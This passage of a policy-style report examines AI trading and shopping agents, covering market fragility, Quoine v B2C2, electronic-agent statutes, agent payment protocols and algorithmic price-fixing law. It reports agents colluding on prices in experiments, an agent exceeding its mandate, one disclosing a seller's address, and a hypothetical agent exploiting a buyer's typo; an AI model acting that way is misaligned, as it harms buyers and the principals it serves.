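Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein, two of the researchers whose simulated traders learned to collude, have since studied programs that plan, meaning that they choose an action partly for its effect on later conditions, as a chess player does. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented the work in October. The abstract, in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a model with a few well-informed speculators, investors who buy when prices rise, and traders with limited capacity to bet against wrong prices.

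Suppose a share is worth $100. Speculators' programs buy together at an average of $102 and push the price to $104. Other investors see the rise and buy too, pushing the price to $112. The speculators then sell together at an average of $108, gaining $6 a share, and the price falls back to $100. The late buyers bear the loss, and their purchases are already binding when they learn why the price rose.

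Goldstein (2026) shows this pattern of a joint bubble and crash-like reversal in slides for a European Central Bank conference. In the accompanying paper, Goldstein argues that regulators cannot judge trading programs one at a time, because each program learns from an environment made up of the others. The result comes from a model, so it does not establish that real traders' programs do this. If they do, faster human approval would not solve the problem, because each purchase looks reasonable by itself.

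Batch auctions would not necessarily prevent such instability. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) models trade in batches and still finds that learning agents can amplify the swings caused by investors who follow trends. Market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, withdraw once stress passes a threshold. They return only after stress has fallen to a lower threshold, so they can stay away even after a short shock has ended.

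### Quoine v B2C2

After the flash crash, the exchanges had rules for cancelling trades. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided a case in which the operator had cancelled trades without a contractual right to do so.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed about 98% of its market-making trades. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that created Quoine's orders. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new orders for trades between the cryptocurrencies ether and bitcoin. By 19 April, few orders remained.

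Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which came from a trading firm called B2C2. B2C2's program normally based its prices on other people's orders. Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed it, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the program would keep running if there were too few orders to use.

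In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times the market price of roughly 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine's exchange settled the trades at once, although the buyers did not have enough bitcoin to pay. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed all the trades.

B2C2 sued and won on breach of contract. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. A risk notice on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court agreed with the trial judge that the notice was not part of the contract.

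Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because of *unilateral mistake*. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows of the mistake. A court may also set aside a contract if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. Both rules are hard to apply when the two sides learn of the contract only after their programs have made it.

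The majority reasoned that both programs were *deterministic*, meaning the same input always produces the same output, so the knowledge that mattered was the programmer's, from the time of programming until the contract. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept 10 bitcoin, and whether he had set the price to exploit that mistake. The judges found that he had not. He had reduced the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10, and had chosen it mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2. The morning after the trades, he e-mailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", which the majority thought unlike the reaction of someone whose plan had worked.

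The majority also held that the buyers had mistakenly believed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contracts. Their programs had traded at the contract price exactly as designed.

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, dissented. He thought any human trader who saw these trades would know at once that something had gone badly wrong. He argued that a court should be able to set them aside if B2C2 realised this as soon as it looked and Quoine could still undo them without harming anyone else. The majority objected that both sides had chosen to trade without a final review, so a court should not add one afterwards. Mance's approach gives more protection to people who make honest errors, but it makes deals less certain. B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin elsewhere before Quoine reversed the trades.

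The majority's test is hard to apply to an LLM because nobody programs its price directly, and the same instructions can produce different offers. The Singapore Court of Appeal also considered the knowledge of a person "running the algorithm", which could include the bicycle's owner. But suppose her agent writes in its private notes that the buyer has probably typed an extra zero, then accepts $560 for the bicycle. Neither she nor the developer knew about the likely mistake, and the judgment does not settle whether the agent's notes count as her knowledge.

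### What the statutes say

US law has long accepted contracts between programs. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as a program that can act or respond without a person's review. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Ordinary contract law determines what those terms mean and whether a party has a defence.

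Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo the result of an error made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This would help a buyer who typed 11 bicycles instead of 1. A buyer whose own AI representative ordered 11 would have a weaker case, because the rule refers to errors by the individual.

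In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact or adapt. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Under Article 8, the other party cannot rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

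That article depends on the user's expectations rather than a programmer's intentions, so it suits LLMs better than the *Quoine* test. It might also have helped Quoine's customers, depending on whether a court considered what B2C2 knew when the programs traded or what it knew the next morning.

These rules don't settle what a principal authorised. According to Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, the agents in Project Deal had a general mandate from a short interview and no specific approval for each sale. The article raises the question of whether an agent that bought its principal a second identical snowboard had exceeded that mandate. If the law treats the agent as the principal's tool, the seller can probably enforce the deal even if the agent exceeded its mandate.

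### Records of authority, and what a buyer can undo

Payment protocols for agents create evidence of what a principal approved. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. In its original design, a principal who is present signs a digital record of the exact goods and price. A principal who will be absent signs a record of conditions in advance, such as buying a used bicycle for at most $70 by Sunday. A third record shows the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the principal was present.

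OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. It gives the store a payment token that works only at that store, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. Visa followed in October 2025 with a protocol that helps stores distinguish approved shopping agents from other bots.

By late November 2026, such protocols were in commercial use, but most agents still paid through stores' ordinary web pages, where the payment record may not show that an agent placed the order. If the bicycle's buyer approved any purchase up to $70, a signed record proves that $56 was within the limit, but it cannot show whether the buyer would have accepted a bicycle without a rear brake.

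The buyer's chance of getting the money back depends mostly on how the agent paid. Card networks let customers dispute a charge if the goods never arrive or do not match the description, so the buyer has a good claim if the listing promised working brakes. The claim is much weaker if the listing mentioned the missing brake and the agent overlooked it. US rules on debit cards and bank transfers generally treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it. Regulators wrote that rule with people in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to AI agents.

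Payments in digital currency are harder to reverse. x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets agents pay websites in *stablecoins*, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Once the payment is final, the payer normally has to ask the recipient for a refund. Some losses can't be refunded. Muse gave a buyer Matt Robb's address, and cancelling the sale could not undo the disclosure.

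### Ten thousand deals an hour

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 deals an hour, and a reviewer who earns $25 an hour can check 30. In a typical hour, 100 small deals lose the company $20 each and one large deal loses $5,000, for a total of $7,000. The table compares four ways to organise the review, assuming that reviewers catch every bad deal they check before it binds.

| Method | Loss prevented per hour | What it misses |
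|---|---|---|
| **Check every deal** | $7,000 | Nothing, but it takes 334 reviewers and costs $8,350 |
| **Check 30 at random** | $21 on average | 99.7% of bad deals |
| **Check the 30 largest** | $5,000 | All 100 small losses |
| **Delay settlement by a day** | $3,500 if staff or customers notice half the losses | Whatever nobody notices in time |

Random checks directly prevent very few bad deals, but they help the reviewer estimate how often the agents make them. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer has a 91% chance of finding at least one. On average, the reviewer finds the first after more than three hours, when the agents have made about 33,000 deals. If a fault spoils every deal, the first check reveals it within two minutes, after about 333 deals.

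Requiring human approval for deals above a set size works well when losses are concentrated in large deals. Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so this rule would probably have missed most of them. A limit on the running total would have caught them quickly. For B2C2's sales, a limit on how far the price could differ from the market price would have worked. Both limits can stop a program as fast as it trades, without a person reviewing each deal.

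Delayed settlement gives people time to check deals, but with 240,000 waiting at any moment, they would still need something to flag the bad ones. Delay also lets either side back out. A buyer who has agreed to pay $56 for a bicycle can keep looking for a day and cancel if one turns up for $50. Stock markets avoid this by binding the parties to a trade immediately and delaying only payment and delivery. Even that delay carries the risk that one side will fail to pay, which is one reason the US shortened it from two business days to one in May 2024.

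Agents at Anthropic already produce more than some employees have time to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, puts the weekly reading time at 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

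These estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, and checking a contract takes longer than reading it. But much of what an agent writes has no consequences, and nobody needs to read it. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours could get through about 9% of the output, compared with 0.3% in the example above.

Waiting for people also causes long delays. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for human input. Such a figure gives a company a strong reason to remove approvals. Wilmers and colleagues report that employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents, so people increasingly supervise the work through summaries. Such a tool would have helped Knight only if someone had read its warnings or connected them to a shut-off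 switch.

### Where the comparison with finance fails

Shares and futures are standardised and have public prices, so a program can recognise a price 250 times the market rate without knowing anything about the buyer. A particular used bicycle has no such reference price. Many bad purchases by AI representatives, like the second snowboard, would also be made at normal prices.

An exchange can also halt trading in a contract and cancel trades under rules that its members have accepted. Agents that deal through separate stores, e-mail and marketplaces have no common operator with that power. A store can stop its own sales, but it cannot take back a bicycle that someone has already collected. Traders who buy something by mistake can usually resell it within minutes. Knight lost about 7% of the combined value of its unwanted positions, while a shopper could easily lose a larger share of the price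 of a sofa that does not fit.

In other respects, ordinary trade is safer. A falling share price can force investors who have borrowed money to sell, but a fall in the price of one bicycle does not force other owners to sell theirs. Most household purchases can wait an hour for approval with little loss, whereas a trading firm that waited an hour would have to withdraw from many of its markets. Shoppers can therefore accept such delays, especially before an agent makes an irreversible payment or gives out a home address.

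## Competition law: court cases, statutes and the need to prove an agreement

In both the United States and the European Union, a buyer who pays $65 for a bicycle that would have cost about $40 under competition can win a case against the two dealers only if someone shows that they coordinated. The high price alone is not enough. Coordination is fairly easy to prove if one dealer's agent proposed a price floor of $65 and the other dealer's agent accepted, but very hard to prove if the two programs arrived at $65 separately.

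### Why a high price is not an offence

Since 1890, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, has prohibited contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read all three words as requiring an agreement. If competitors agree to fix prices, the agreement is illegal whatever its effect, and the people who made it can go to prison. Courts assess most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

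Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers *concerted practices* as well as agreements. In 1972 the Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching a full agreement. In 1975 it added that a firm may still adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or will probably do. Article 102 prohibits unfairly high prices, but only by dominant sellers, and authorities rarely bring such cases.

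The legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic defence of this approach in 1962. He argued that a seller with few rivals has to consider how they will respond to a price cut. If a court ordered the seller to ignore their likely response, the seller would not know what to charge, and the court would end up setting prices. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who tacitly keep prices up have in effect agreed to do so, and that the law could punish them. US courts have mostly followed Turner.

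Plaintiffs rarely have a recording of a cartel meeting, so US courts let them prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence. They must show that competitors behaved alike and that there were also *plus factors*. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel prices, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed three: a motive to collude, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. The first two prove little in a market with few sellers, where each may avoid cutting prices simply because it expects the others to cut theirs too.

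### Software that carries out a human cartel

David Topkins, an executive at an online poster seller, agreed with competitors in 2013 to align the prices of certain posters on Amazon Marketplace. They adopted pricing algorithms to do this, and Topkins wrote code to carry out the agreement. In 2015 he agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined another poster seller, Trod, £163,371 for agreeing with a competitor, GB eye, not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site. Both firms used repricing software to carry out their agreement. GB eye, which had reported the cartel, was not fined.

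Neither case needed new law. People made the agreement, and the software saved them the work of checking and changing prices.

### Rivals connected by one provider

The law is less clear when the sellers never talk to each other but all deal with the same software company. US lawyers call the illegal version a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy. The software company is the hub, its contracts with the sellers are the spokes, and an agreement among the sellers is the rim. Without that agreement, the sellers only have separate contracts with the same supplier.

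The Court of Justice dealt with such a case in *Eturas* (2016). In August 2009 the administrator of a Lithuanian booking system messaged travel agencies through the system to announce a 3% cap on online discounts, and changed the software to apply it. Agencies could still give larger discounts but had to take extra technical steps. The court held that if an agency knew of the message, a national court may presume that it took part in a concerted practice. The agency could rebut this by showing that it had publicly objected, told the authorities or regularly given larger discounts. But proof that the administrator sent the message was not enough by itself to show that an agency had read it. If a dealer's AI representative received such a message and the dealer never saw it, a court would have to decide whether the dealer knew of it.

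Two US appeals courts have reached different results in cases about hotel software from Cendyn. The company's GuestRev program recommends room rates and can enter them directly into a hotel's booking system.

| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement among the hotels** | Plaintiffs dropped this claim on appeal | Plaintiffs alleged it |
| **Confidential data** | No allegation that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another | Alleged that the software processed the hotels' data together |
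| **Recommendations that hotels accepted** | 90%, according to the complaint | 90%, according to the complaint |
| **Result** | Court upheld dismissal, August 2025 | Court let the case proceed, July 2026 |

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Bea (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that hotels do not restrain trade by independently buying the same advice, even if each knows that its competitors use the software. He compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from such a firm that guests like to sleep late, they may all start to charge for a later check-out, but each still has as much reason as before to take customers from the others. Bea left open whether the result would change if Cendyn had shared confidential information among the hotels, and whether a hotel restrains trade when it gives a third party binding control over its prices.

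The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, objected that the decision puts shared pricing software beyond the rule of reason, even though experts agree that such software can raise prices. The plaintiffs made a similar argument to the Supreme Court, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*. The court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

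In the Atlantic City case, the plaintiffs alleged that Cendyn had told the hotels they would benefit from each other's current, private data. Staff needed special permission to override recommendations, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it overrode them. A Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The Third Circuit found this significant because a casino has an unusually strong reason to fill its rooms with people who might gamble.

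US consumer prices rose by about 14% over those three years, which accounts for more than half the increase and makes the price figures weaker evidence. The Las Vegas plaintiffs also complained that the software made hotels accept lower occupancy in return for higher rates, but Bea saw nothing anticompetitive in a hotel choosing profit over occupancy. The alleged exchange of data is stronger evidence. The Third Circuit borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC): if a man named Bob may not collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and tell each one what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

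Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs still have to prove what they alleged. In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) suggest that the disagreement between the two courts could bring the question back to the Supreme Court. But the two decisions may not conflict. Holland & Knight (2026) point to a lower court that dismissed a hotel case because the complaint did not allege that the algorithm ran on pooled data, and *Gibson* expressly left open how the law treats algorithms that do.

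### RealPage

The largest case about a common provider concerns RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. A 2022 ProPublica investigation reported that legal experts thought the way RealPage helped landlords set rents could lead to cartel-like behaviour. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large property managers in January 2025.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that RealPage and the landlords agreed to share sensitive information, that they agreed to use software that aligned their prices, and that RealPage used its store of data to monopolise the market for such software. Two RealPage products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, took data directly from the programs landlords used to run their buildings and used it to advise competing landlords. The data covered rental applications, signed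 leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts. A third product, LRO, relied on data that landlords typed in.

Some features also pushed recommendations upwards. The software calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' rents, and its recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. If the range was $1,800 to $2,200, for example, it might recommend $2,300 but never $1,700. Landlords also allegedly discussed pricing strategy and private market data at meetings that RealPage organised. That claim is close to a traditional cartel case and does not depend on how the algorithm works.

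RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025. When the software recommends a rent, it may now use only public data and the owner's own private data, with narrow exceptions. One exception lets a new building with too little history borrow data from a building in another metropolitan area. RealPage may still train its models on private data from many landlords if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases, but it generally may not train them on rents. Its three existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new models may not distinguish any areas within the country.

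The settlement also changes the features of RealPage's software. A landlord now sets the limits on price movements, and the software must allow price decreases as large as the increases it allows. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make recommendations hard to reject, and it may not host discussions of pricing strategy. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which may be extended by 18 months, and the government may inspect the code. The terms last seven years, though the government can end them after four.

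A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case was still active at that point, according to WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station. RealPage also paid no damages under the deal, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press.

Renters obtained money through private lawsuits. The first suits, filed in late 2022 and early 2023, named RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. A Tennessee court has since approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, describes the class as people who rented in buildings licensed for the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants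 who settled deny wrongdoing.

Several landlords have made separate deals with the states. LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026), and Greystar also paid $7 million. Two more landlords settled with the District of Columbia (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

Whether these sums will deter anyone depends on how much landlords gained. If coordination cost renters about $1.26 billion in 2019, as Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies, the $360 million fund equals less than four months of that cost. But the estimate is disputed, and plaintiffs who settle accept less because they might lose at trial.

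The landlords are also allowed to all keep using the same software. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, a law firm's commentary, says they can carry on mostly as usual. According to Nelson, in *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, RealPage's lawyer presented the deal as approval of changes the company had already made to its products. The settlement deals well with the exchange of current confidential data. It would do less about the problem Cao and Hu describe, where two sellers end up with high prices because they follow correlated advice from the same AI model, without seeing each other's data.

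### New statutes in California and New York

California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a *common pricing algorithm* as any method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence a price or another commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it prohibits users and distributors from coercing another person to adopt the algorithm's recommendations.

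AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. A plaintiff under California's competition statute must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but does not have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million.

If both bicycle dealers gave an LLM each other's public prices and asked what to charge, the LLM might well count as a common pricing algorithm, because the definition does not require the data to be secret. The statute makes an agreement easier to allege, but the dealers would still not break the law unless they had conspired or one had coerced the other.

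New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It applies to software that collects information such as rents, supply or lease dates from two or more owners or managers, analyses it, and recommends rents, renewal terms or occupancy levels. A landlord may not knowingly or recklessly set terms based on such recommendations. Nobody has to prove that the landlords agreed with each other, so New York has largely dropped, for this industry, the requirement that protected the Las Vegas hotels.

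The New York law also goes further than the federal settlement because it does not exempt public data. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block it, arguing that a ban on advice based on public information violates the right to free speech. If that argument succeeds, it could limit other laws that restrict what pricing software may recommend. A ban limited to private data would be easier to defend, but it would not cover most of the data a shop's pricing program uses.

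### Prices that programs reach by themselves

No court appears to have punished sellers whose separate programs arrived at high prices without an agreement or a common provider. The nearest case involves a single company, Amazon. In September 2023 the FTC accused it of using an algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to find products whose prices other online stores would raise if Amazon did. According to the complaint, Amazon then raised those prices and kept them up after the other stores followed. The FTC alleged no agreement with those stores and relied on its power under section 5 of the FTC Act to stop *unfair methods of competition*. Amazon replied that the program was meant to prevent price matching from producing unsustainably low prices, and that it had stopped using the program years earlier.

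Even in this case, the FTC alleges that people designed a program to exploit rivals' reactions, which is much more than two dealers do when each tells an LLM to maximise profit.

Competition authorities have mostly explained who is responsible for what software does, and have said less about what counts as an agreement between programs. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission compares an algorithm to an employee or consultant working under a firm's direction, so a firm cannot escape liability by saying that the algorithm set the price. The CMA took a similar view of AI agents in its March 2026 guidance on consumer law, which states that a business is responsible for what its agent does, even if another company supplied the agent. In 2017, the OECD asked whether the legal concept of an agreement needed revising for algorithms, but it did not settle on a new definition.

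In the United States, the FTC and the Justice Department argued in 2024 that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm to set their starting prices, even if their final prices differ. Arnold & Porter (2025) add that, in the agencies' view, a provider can invite competitors to act together, and they can accept by signing up, without contacting one another directly. When the Justice Department announced the RealPage settlement, it said that competing companies must make their pricing decisions independently. How that principle applies is clear for landlords who share data, but much less clear for two dealers who independently choose programs that watch each other's prices.

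### Whether the law has a gap

The argument that competition law has a gap rests on two premises: sellers' software can harm buyers without an agreement, and the law punishes only agreements and similar coordination. If both are true, some of the harm goes unpunished.

The first premise is well supported as a claim about what can happen. Programs have reached supracompetitive prices in theory and in simulations, and margins at German petrol stations rose after rivals adopted pricing software. How often this happens is less certain, and no field study has measured it for LLMs. People also kept prices high through tacit collusion long before they had software, so the premise does not show that the gap is new or growing. It would show that only if software made tacit collusion work in markets where it used to fail, such as those with eight or ten sellers. Fast repricing makes this possible in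 theory, but prices fell in the simulations as the number of sellers rose.

The second premise is too strong. Section 5 of the FTC Act can apply without an agreement, although courts have limited it. In 1984 an appeals court overturned an FTC order against four makers of petrol additives whose separate pricing practices made it easier for them to match prices. The court required evidence that the firms had an anticompetitive purpose, or at least that they lacked an independent business reason for the practices. Firms have an obvious business reason to use most pricing software. The CMA can also investigate a whole market and order changes without finding that anyone broke the law, and Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. These powers mainly change future conduct rather than punish past conduct, so firms keep what they have already earned.

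Defenders of existing law also point to merger control, which lets an authority block a merger that would make tacit collusion easier. This prevents some harm, but it does nothing in a market that already has only two sellers, or when rivals adopt similar software without merging. Merger control can also apply to software providers, but authorities may not foresee the danger. The Justice Department examined RealPage's purchase of LRO in 2017 and let it go ahead.

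A gap therefore remains, but it is narrower than the argument suggests. It is narrowest where rivals send private data to one provider, because US courts can treat that as evidence of agreement and EU courts can treat it as a concerted practice. It is widest where each seller runs its own agent on public prices. The Third Circuit did not dispute warnings that existing doctrine may be poorly equipped for future technology. Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, also write in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* that current law struggles with purely automated collusion.

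Fines may not be the right way for legislators to close the gap, because Turner's objection still applies to a dealer who broke no rule he could have known about and could not tell that $65 was too high. The objection is weaker for software, because a court can order a firm not to give its program a rival's prices, but it cannot order a shopkeeper to forget how a rival will react.

### Prompts and shared models as evidence

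Suppose investigators find that one dealer told his agent, "Stay at $65 as long as the other shop does." This shows he hoped to avoid competition. In the United States it doesn't prove an agreement, even if the other dealer independently gave his agent the same instruction, because each was only reacting to what he expected the other to do. If the dealers had shown each other their prompts beforehand, the case would resemble Topkins's.

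A prompt such as "maximise long-run profit" proves even less, since Bea regards pricing for profit as the way firms compete. Yet small differences in wording can change prices a lot, in ways a seller may not foresee. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two Gemini agents decide how much of two products to make. With a prompt about efficiency, each agent specialised in one product within two rounds. With a prompt about beating the competitor, they had only partly specialised after five rounds. Specialisation does not by itself show that buyers paid more, but the experiment illustrates why an innocent prompt is weak evidence that the outcome was harmless.

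Jain and Kiran want regulators to say when similar prompts create a risk of liability. Similarity alone would be a poor test, because thousands of shops might copy a template from the same help page. Similar prompts would be stronger evidence of an agreement if the provider had advertised the template as a way for everyone to avoid price wars, and sellers had adopted it knowing that their competitors were doing the same. Those facts would fit the US agencies' theory of an invitation and its acceptance.

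Choosing the same model as a rival is even weaker evidence. Under *Gibson*, a seller may knowingly pick the same provider as its competitors. A plaintiff would need more, such as an understanding that the provider would use each seller's private data to advise the others. An agreement between sellers to choose the same model would be different. The Justice Department's settlement with Willow Bridge, one of the property managers in the RealPage case, forbids the company from agreeing with a competitor on which pricing product to use.

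If agents send each other messages, those messages may be excellent evidence of an agreement, as in the simulated vending contests where agents proposed price floors by email. A court must then decide whether the agents' principals are responsible. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a firm can be liable for an outside contractor's collusion if the contractor acted under the firm's direction or control, if the firm knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. Published experiments in which agents form cartels without prompting make it harder for a firm to claim that it could not have foreseen collusion by its own agents.

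### Four proposals for reform

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit certain pricing rules outright. He argued that courts look for communication between people because they cannot observe people's strategies. A program's strategy can be inspected, so an authority could examine the code or feed the program different prices and see how it responds. The authority could then ban programs that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for price cuts.

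This would catch the tacit collusion that section 1 does not cover, but the rule would be hard to write. A program that matches a competitor's price cut may be punishing it or simply competing, and a ban on matching could protect high prices. A ban on punishment would also miss programs that keep prices up without threats. Nobody can read an LLM's pricing rule from its code, so an authority would have to rely on tests such as Tran and Yu's forced price cuts.

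A second proposal would require firms to test their agents before use or obtain a certificate for them. Jain and Kiran suggest that firms simulate markets with many versions of a prompt and look for unintended coordination. Neves and Bussmann built such a simulation for regulators. Competition in the simulated market would lead to a price of 6 and a cartel would charge 8, and the agents kept prices above 6. The Willow Bridge settlement already uses certification in a limited form. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge must give the government a certificate from any outside provider whose pricing software it adopts, or accept a monitor.

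That certificate covers the data and features in the product, which a provider can check. Certifying that an agent will not collude is much harder. In the experiments with LLMs, the result changed with the opponent, the wording of the prompt, the information on rivals' prices and even the unit of currency. A test with one set of rivals is little guide to how the agent will behave with another, and the provider may update the model a month later. The cost of certification would also burden small shops most, which could push them towards a few certified providers and make their prices more alike.

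Compulsory records would cost less. A firm would keep its prompts, its agents' messages and the prices those agents saw, and hand these over in an investigation. The RealPage and Willow Bridge settlements already give the government access to documents and code. With such records, an authority could find a proposal to fix prices and rerun a market with one price changed, but the records may reveal little about tacit collusion. Only the authority should see the prompts, because a dealer who can read a rival's prompt knows how the rival will respond to a price cut, which makes it easier to keep prices high.

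The last proposal is to make the principal liable for whatever its agent does. This gives the firm that profits from the agent a reason to supervise it and prevents a seller from blaming the software for a cartel. European guidelines already come close to this position. But liability for an agent's acts helps only if those acts are illegal. If two agents reach $65 without an agreement, their principals have nothing to be liable for, unless legislators also make the high price an offence, which would bring back Turner's problem. Small sellers could also object that they cannot inspect or retrain the model they rent. Part of the liability could instead fall on the provider, as it can under AB 325, which covers anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy.
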